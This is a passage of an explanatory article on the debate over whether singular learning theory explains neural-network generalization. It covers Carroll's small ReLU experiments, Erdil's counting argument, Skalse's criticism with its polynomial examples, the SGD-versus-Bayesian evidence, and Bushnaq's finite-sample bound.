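### Experiments on small ReLU networks

Later in the series, Carroll turned to ReLU networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and one output. Rescaling alone makes them singular, because at every parameter setting it gives at least one direction in which the parameters can change without changing the output.

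Carroll's thesis classified all the parameter settings that compute a given function. If the network has no spare neurons, the only symmetries besides rescaling are swapping neurons and, in special cases, reversing them. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 and ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) are the same function, although each neuron in the second is active exactly where its counterpart in the first is not. This reversal works only because the neurons' slopes add up to zero. A spare neuron either contributes nothing or splits a contribution with another neuron that switches on at the same boundary.

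The experiments tested which of these equivalent arrangements gets the most posterior probability. Carroll borrowed two terms from physics. A phase is a region around one kind of solution, and a phase transition is a sharp change in how the posterior spreads over the phases when something else varies gradually. To find the posterior, Carroll drew 20,000 samples in each of four runs for every true function.

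In the first experiment, a network with two hidden neurons learned from data generated by another two-neuron network. Carroll rotated the weights of the data-generating network toward each other until a single neuron could compute the same function. At that point, weight settings with one idle neuron held nearly all the posterior probability, although settings that used both neurons could also match the true function exactly. The posterior began to favor the one-neuron settings before the rotation ended, when one neuron could still only approximate the true function. Both results agree with the free energy formula.

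The second experiment used three neurons whose slopes added up to zero at the end, so that two arrangements computed the same function. In one of them, all three neurons are active in the middle region and cancel out, but the posterior put more probability on the other. Carroll suspected that the two arrangements have the same learning coefficient, λ, and differ only in finer details of the geometry. If so, λ doesn't explain the difference in probability.

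Even the first result calls for caution. Estimating λ by sampling was too difficult, so Carroll judged the phases from plots of the samples. The initial distribution was centered on zero, which by itself favors arrangements with an idle neuron. The preference persisted with a wider distribution, but the sampler became unstable. Strictly speaking, λ isn't defined here, because ReLU networks aren't analytic. Carroll relied instead on a bound by Watanabe that uses the number of parameters in the smallest network able to compute the function. That number is five if the network needs one neuron and nine if it needs two.

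The transitions also happened as the true function changed, rather than during training. Carroll said that explaining change over SGD steps was one of the fundamental open questions.

### What the authors conceded

Hoogland and Carroll both described the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD as a serious weakness. Hoogland called it the "overall biggest source of doubt". Carroll wrote "This is why neural networks can generalize well!" but qualified it with "...sort of", explaining that SGD doesn't necessarily find the regions the posterior favors.

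Hoogland also acknowledged that the theory's "generalization error" is contrived and not what machine learning researchers usually mean by the term. A reader raised the same point with Carroll, saying they saw no evidence that parameter settings with low λ are the useful solutions that trained networks reach. Carroll answered that "the case is really quite closed" in the Bayesian setting, but that nobody knew yet for SGD.

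Hoogland also had reservations about the assumption that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, which never holds for real data. Watanabe's 2013 version of the formula, which Carroll used, drops this assumption but requires a technical condition on the variance instead.

The concession about curvature came closest to the 2022 posts. Hoogland apologized for the "Hessian-shaming" and expected small eigenvalues to be a useful proxy for how well a particular model generalizes, though less useful than zero eigenvalues. The loss K(w) = 0.0001w² shows why small eigenvalues can matter. Its λ is 1/2, so the theory counts w as a full parameter. But if w can only lie between −1 and 1, even 10,000 examples barely narrow it down, because nK never exceeds 1.

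Hoogland was less worried about relying on the limit of infinite data, remarking that a few trillion words or word fragments of training text are closer to infinity than to zero. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* later disputed this, arguing that because neural networks have so many parameters, the error of the approximation at finite data can be very large, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. If so, the number of training examples must be judged relative to the size of the network, and a trillion may not be enough.

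### Erdil's counting argument

By 18 June 2023, two days into Carroll's series, the AI researcher Ege Erdil had proposed doing without the algebraic geometry. Computers store parameters with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of settings, and *My impression of singular learning theory* argues that one can just count how many of them compute each function. If a network has 100 one-bit parameters and a function depends on only 10 of them, then 2⁹⁰ settings compute it. If the function depends on 50, then 2⁵⁰ settings compute it, about a trillion times fewer.

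Erdil assumed that SGD's random steps make it end up at each parameter setting with a probability that depends only on the loss. Among functions that fit equally well, SGD would then reach one with a trillion times as many settings a trillion times as often. Functions with many settings take few bits to specify, so they are simple, and the network generalizes for the same reason as in Hoogland's post.

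One commenter replied that this is nearly the volume definition of λ, which needs only calculus. Resolution of singularities is used to calculate λ, and counting doesn't make that easier because the count depends on how the computer stores its numbers. Another commenter agreed with Erdil that the idea of a bias toward simple functions dated to the 1990s. The theory added that the posterior gathers around the most singular points as data accumulate, but this commenter saw no reason why SGD should tend toward them.

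The longest exchange was about the model f = θ₁θ₂x when the true function is zero. The loss is θ₁²θ₂², as in the table above, and every setting with zero loss gives the same function. Counting settings per function therefore can't distinguish the crossing at (0, 0) from a point such as (0, 1), but the theory favors the crossing. Erdil replied that the crossing has more settings with near-zero loss around it, so a count that groups almost identical functions also favors it.

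In the theory, the crossing's advantage is weaker than this discussion suggests, because λ is 1/2 everywhere on both lines and only the logarithm favors the crossing. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the settings where both are smaller than 0.1 in size make up 1 percent of the square. They have about 42 percent of the posterior probability with a million examples and 69 percent with a trillion.

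Erdil asked why anyone should care which parameter setting is more likely if the function is the same. A commenter replied that training stops before it reaches a perfect setting. Near (0, 1), if θ₁ is still 0.1 when it should be 0, the output is 0.1x, while near (0, 0), with both parameters at 0.1, it is only 0.01x. The commenter admitted that a more convincing example would have perfect settings that behave differently on unseen data, but nobody in the thread supplied one.

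Erdil accepted that counting at a fixed precision misses how preferences change as data accumulate, which the n^(1/4) in Carroll's example describes. But Erdil could not see how this led to any new prediction about neural networks. If smoothness were essential to generalization, networks should have got worse as engineers moved to lower-precision numbers, and Erdil didn't think they had. This is evidence against taking the smooth picture literally, but not against using it as an approximation.

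Erdil's shortcut has the same weakness as the theory it was meant to replace. One commenter linked a paper suggesting that SGD's randomness varies across the loss landscape, in which case the probability of a parameter setting would not depend on its loss alone. A calculation in another comment, based on the post's assumptions, put the best learning rate, or step size, for a large language model far from what engineers use.

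## Does the argument explain why neural networks generalize?

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the June 2023 workshop, thought the argument did not explain why neural networks generalize. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), posted that November, he argues that generalization is only puzzling when data are scarce relative to what a model can express. His example is a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits. With unlimited data, solutions that fail on new digits would eventually stop fitting the training data, and classical statistics already explains that case.

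When data are scarce, the functions a Bayesian learner favors depend on its prior (the initial spread of probability over parameter settings) and its parameter-function map (which function each setting produces). Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any sufficiently smooth map. The theorems therefore cover learners that generalize badly from small samples as well as those that generalize well, and Skalse concluded that they can't explain why neural networks generalize well.

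Murfet replied that people mean two things by the generalization puzzle. One is how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, when the BIC penalizes every parameter. The other is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalize on real data.

Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how neural networks can generalize. In a classical model with d parameters and n training examples, the expected excess loss is d/(2n), which would be 5 for 500,000 parameters and 50,000 pictures. Guessing among ten digits at random gives a loss of 2.3. In a singular model the expected excess loss is λ/n, which would be 0.01 for a model of the same size with λ = 500. Both figures assume that the large-sample formulas hold. Murfet listed that assumption among the remaining gaps, along with the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD.

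Murfet wrote that the theory gives no deep reason why neural networks generalize. Its only results specific to neural networks were values and bounds for λ in a few simple architectures. But in the theory, the expected loss of a network drawn from the posterior is roughly L + (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity defined by Watanabe. This reduces the question to why L, λ and ν are low for networks trained on natural data.

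Skalse said this was exactly the criticism, and agreed that the reduction was non-trivial. But Skalse wanted to study the parameter-function map directly, while Murfet thought the theory was most useful for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training.

### The fifteen-parameter polynomial

Skalse supported the criticism with a model that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

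In Skalse's example, the only training point is (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient (λ) because it leaves the most directions in which the parameters can move freely, so the learner favors the most complicated of the five functions.

In the original version, the products were in the opposite order, with θ₁ alone as the constant term and a product of five parameters as the coefficient of x⁴. A commenter objected that a constant solution then had "14 local degrees of freedom" and by far the lowest λ, and Skalse reversed the order. Murfet had written earlier that it wasn't obvious which solution had the lower λ, and nobody in the thread calculated it.

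The order does not matter. Suppose the true function is one of the five and the inputs vary enough to determine every coefficient. Up to constant factors, the excess loss is the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so λ is the sum of the coefficients' contributions.

- If the true coefficient is 1, the squared error is an expression like (θ₂θ₃ − 1)². It rises quadratically as the parameters leave the curve θ₂θ₃ = 1, so it contributes 1/2.
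- If the true coefficient is 0, the squared error is an expression like θ₂²θ₃², which also contributes 1/2, as at the crossing of two lines.

The total is 5/2 for all five functions in both versions of the model. Measuring the loss only at the training point (1, 1) doesn't support Skalse's claim either, because changing θ₁ alone always changes f(1), so λ is 1/2 at every perfect fit.

Skalse was still right about this learner's bias. A product of five random numbers is often close to 0 and seldom close to 1. If each parameter is drawn uniformly from between −2 and 2, the model is about 17 times as likely to start with all its coefficients within 0.1 of those of x⁴ as within 0.1 of those of the constant 1. This bias affects the powers of log ε in the volume V(ε), but not the exponent λ. In this example, then, λ does not reflect the learner's bias, which is a different failure from the one Skalse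 described.

A two-parameter model does what Skalse wanted. Let f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴.

| True function | Perfect setting | Excess loss nearby, up to constant factors | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | a = 0, b = 0 | a² + b⁶ | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| 1 | a = 1, b = −1 | (a − 1)² + (b + 1)² | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

Because b is cubed, small changes in b near 0 barely affect the coefficient of x⁴. The coefficient is within 0.001 of 1 whenever b is between −0.1 and 0.1, but it is within 0.001 of 0 only on an interval about 300 times narrower. The constant function therefore has the higher λ, even though most people would call it simpler.

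Murfet accepted that such models exist. Skalse's objection relies on a notion of simplicity close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Murfet said that λ instead measures how much more information it takes to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right. Since V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, halving the remaining excess loss takes about λ more bits of precision. In the two-parameter model, that is 2/3 of a bit when the truth is x⁴ and one bit when the truth is 1.

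Several commenters thought that λ tracks the complexity of the true function better in neural networks than in these polynomials. For example, if a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, a network with four has a spare neuron, and the extra freedom lowers λ. If the data require all four neurons, the network has no such freedom and λ is higher.

Skalse agreed that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, and called the polynomial artificial and cherry-picked. But Watanabe's theorems don't establish that link, which is an additional fact about the parameter-function map. To explain generalization, one also has to assume that the world resembles the output of small networks.

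### How readers came to think the matter was settled

Skalse criticized, among other things, Hoogland's chain of equivalences, which links complex singularities to better generalization, and the title of Carroll's post, *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Murfet first answered that networks do obey Occam's razor in the sense of the free energy formula. Skalse asked whether the polynomial wouldn't also obey it.

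Murfet then conceded that people at the workshop and elsewhere had come away believing that the theory explained why networks generalize, and called the criticism of the messaging on LessWrong fair. Carroll defended the title as ambiguous enough, and said that when almost nobody had heard of the theory, it was reasonable to get readers' attention first and explain the limits later. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré suggested stating at the very start what people want explained and how much of it the theory currently covers, perhaps in a table.

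The stronger reading persisted after the exchange. The summary of a 2025 talk by Hoogland, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, begins "Singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalize". In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter thought the theory had already explained why SGD generalizes on overparameterized networks. Murfet replied that it had not. The theory gives a framework in which Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly, but showing that good generalization is possible doesn't explain why it happens.

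A reader of Hoogland's post had raised a different objection, to the claim that older theory goes wrong by counting parameters. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory, a central part of classical learning theory, measures a model by its VC dimension rather than its number of parameters. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the model can label in every possible way, and redundant parameters don't increase it. For example, a rule that answers yes when θ₁θ₂x is positive has two parameters, but it can express exactly the same classifications as a rule with one, so its VC dimension is the same.

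Hoogland answered that VC theory fails for another reason. It bounds the worst case over everything a model can express, and since large networks can fit random labels, the worst case is always bad. He argued that a useful theory has to take the actual data into account, as λ does. The reader accepted this but still held that singularities are not an argument against VC theory, and Hoogland agreed that the complaint about parameter counting applies to the BIC rather than to VC theory.

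### Is SGD close to Bayesian sampling?

Skalse's alternative explanation of generalization was that simple functions have exponentially more parameter settings than complex ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like drawing at random from the settings that fit the data. So Skalse, unlike most critics, did not consider the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning a serious problem for Watanabe's theory. Murfet thought the difference was probably larger than Skalse believed.

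The main evidence came from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues, 2021), which Skalse had co-written. The researchers trained many networks from random starting points and treated each pattern of answers on a small test set as a function. With 100 two-way questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns. They recorded how often SGD reached each pattern and compared this with an estimate of that pattern's Bayesian posterior probability, based on the theory of extremely wide networks. The two agreed closely, and both favored patterns with few errors, although training settings caused smaller differences.

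In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein got more mixed results when they compared networks trained with SGD to networks with random weights that happened to fit a small training set. Making networks deeper hurt generalization in both groups, so the architecture was responsible. Making them wider helped, but Peleg and Hein traced that benefit to SGD, so random sampling would not account for one of the reasons larger networks do well.

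A reader responding to *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* argued that Bayesian conditioning and SGD are typically completely different learning algorithms, because SGD searches locally. A commenter under Skalse's post made a similar argument, citing networks trained on modular addition, which sometimes memorize the answers even though a general solution is available. Skalse replied that memorizing solutions also have some posterior probability, so one would have to check whether SGD finds them more often than that probability predicts.

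### Are networks biased toward simple functions?

In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the first half of Skalse's explanation using the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Most of these functions are complex, so a learner with no preference among functions that fit would nearly always choose a complex one. Randomly initialized networks were biased toward simple functions strongly enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. When the researchers changed the spread of the initial weights to weaken this bias, the networks generalized worse on simple targets. The researchers also accurately predicted what SGD-trained networks learned by combining the measured prior with the functions' errors on the data.

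This is good evidence that the prior matters, at least where researchers can measure it this thoroughly, but it doesn't show where the bias comes from. One of Skalse's commenters noted that no parameter-function map with a short description, polynomials included, can give much probability to very complex functions. Such a map can still give little probability to many simple functions that are useful in practice. The question is why neural networks miss fewer of these useful functions, and neither Skalse's account nor λ answers it.

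### Does the learning coefficient predict test error?

Researchers can estimate λ near a trained network by sampling parameter settings around it. In October 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues, including Hoogland and Murfet, published *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which applied such estimates to Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They compressed the models in several ways, such as storing each parameter with fewer bits, and found that how much compression the models tolerated was closely related to their estimated λ, in some cases linearly.

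The result supports interpreting λ as a measure of complexity in real language models, but it doesn't show that a lower λ means lower test error. Within a single training run, λ should rise as test error falls, because language models become more complex as they learn. To help explain why neural networks generalize, λ has to distinguish between networks that fit their training data equally well.

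*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* comes closer to that comparison, but it measures the volume of nearby parameter settings with similar behavior instead of λ. Overfitted networks that did badly on new data occupied smaller volumes. Volume at a fixed tolerance includes the constant factors that λ leaves out, so a relationship between volume and test error may not hold for λ.

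*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for λ in a simple case, shallow networks with quadratic neurons, and treats delayed generalization as a move between basins. But *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) describes the relationship between local λ and generalization as so far empirical, without a theoretical guarantee. The theorem that the expected Bayesian error is λ/n doesn't provide such a guarantee for SGD, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) also notes.

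*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that Watanabe's guarantees require the singularity to be exact. With finite data, though, a model can behave as if a near-singularity were exact. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², λ is strictly 1/2, because the quadratic term is larger very close to zero. But the quartic term is larger when w is above 0.01, where both terms equal 10⁻⁸, so with up to roughly 100 million examples the model behaves more as if λ were 1/4.

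In 2023 Murfet reported being pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked on small samples in a toy model. In the 2026 discussion, Murfet argued that similar expansions are highly successful across applied mathematics, and that theory alone can't show where they hold, so experiments are needed. A critic replied that working through particular cases on paper could also help settle the question. The critic guessed that heavily overparameterized networks already generalize correctly at sample sizes where the terms the theory treats as minor still outweigh the others.

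### Bushnaq's bound for shifted data and finite samples

Lucius Bushnaq, who cowrote the August 2022 post on basin broadness, tried to do without the large-sample limit. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) notes that the standard theory assumes unlimited data and examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The second assumption makes it hard to say whether a network that learned to classify animals from outdoor photographs will also recognize them indoors. Watanabe had earlier coauthored work on shifted inputs, but it also concerned the large-sample limit.

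Algorithmic information theory (AIT) studies the lengths of programs. Its best-known learner, Solomonoff induction, is a Bayesian method with a prior over all programs. No computer can run it, but its total prediction error has a bound that holds for any amount of data and any sequence of inputs. Bushnaq derived a similar bound with parameter settings in place of programs.

The learner in the derivation updates by Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior over a finite box of parameter settings. Some probabilistic program generates yes-or-no labels, and the inputs may come from anywhere. For any setting w* in the box and any tolerance ε, the learner's expected total loss over N examples, in bits, is at most

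C(w*, ε) + Nε + the expected total loss of w*.

C(w*, ε) is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box filled by settings whose log-probabilities agree with those of w* to within ε on every possible input. This is the number of bits needed to pick out w* to that precision.

The proof starts from a Bayesian's total loss, which is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the settings in the box assign to the whole series of labels. Dropping the terms for settings that don't match w* can only lower this average. Each remaining setting assigns the series at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does. Taking logarithms gives the three terms.

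Suppose that about a millionth of the box, or 2⁻²⁰, matches w* to within 0.01 bits per example. Over 1,000 examples, the learner loses at most 20 + 10 = 30 bits more than w*, or 0.03 bits per example. This bound holds even if w* is imperfect and N is small. Reducing ε shrinks the second term but raises C, so it is more worthwhile when N is large.

For the argument to cover shifted data, the settings must agree on every input the learner might meet, not just on average over the training distribution. The original post suggested that this would make C smaller than the corresponding quantity in Watanabe's theory. A later revision, written at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, corrects this to "as large as or larger", since fewer settings meet the stricter condition.

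The bound also limits only the total loss. Outdoor photographs may contain no information about the parameters that matter indoors, so most of the 30 bits of loss can come after the move. Giving the correct label a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits, so even if w* is nearly perfect, the bound allows three such mistakes in a row on the first indoor pictures.

The bound is also not specific to neural networks, because the proof works for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials. It is useful only if some good predictor fills a reasonably large share of the box. Bushnaq conjectured that some architectures might be almost as good in this respect as a prior over programs with limited time and memory, but thought this was probably false for architectures in general. An attempt to prove the conjecture for transformers that write out intermediate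 steps ran into difficulty because unused parameters, which can take any value under a uniform prior, kept interfering with the computation.
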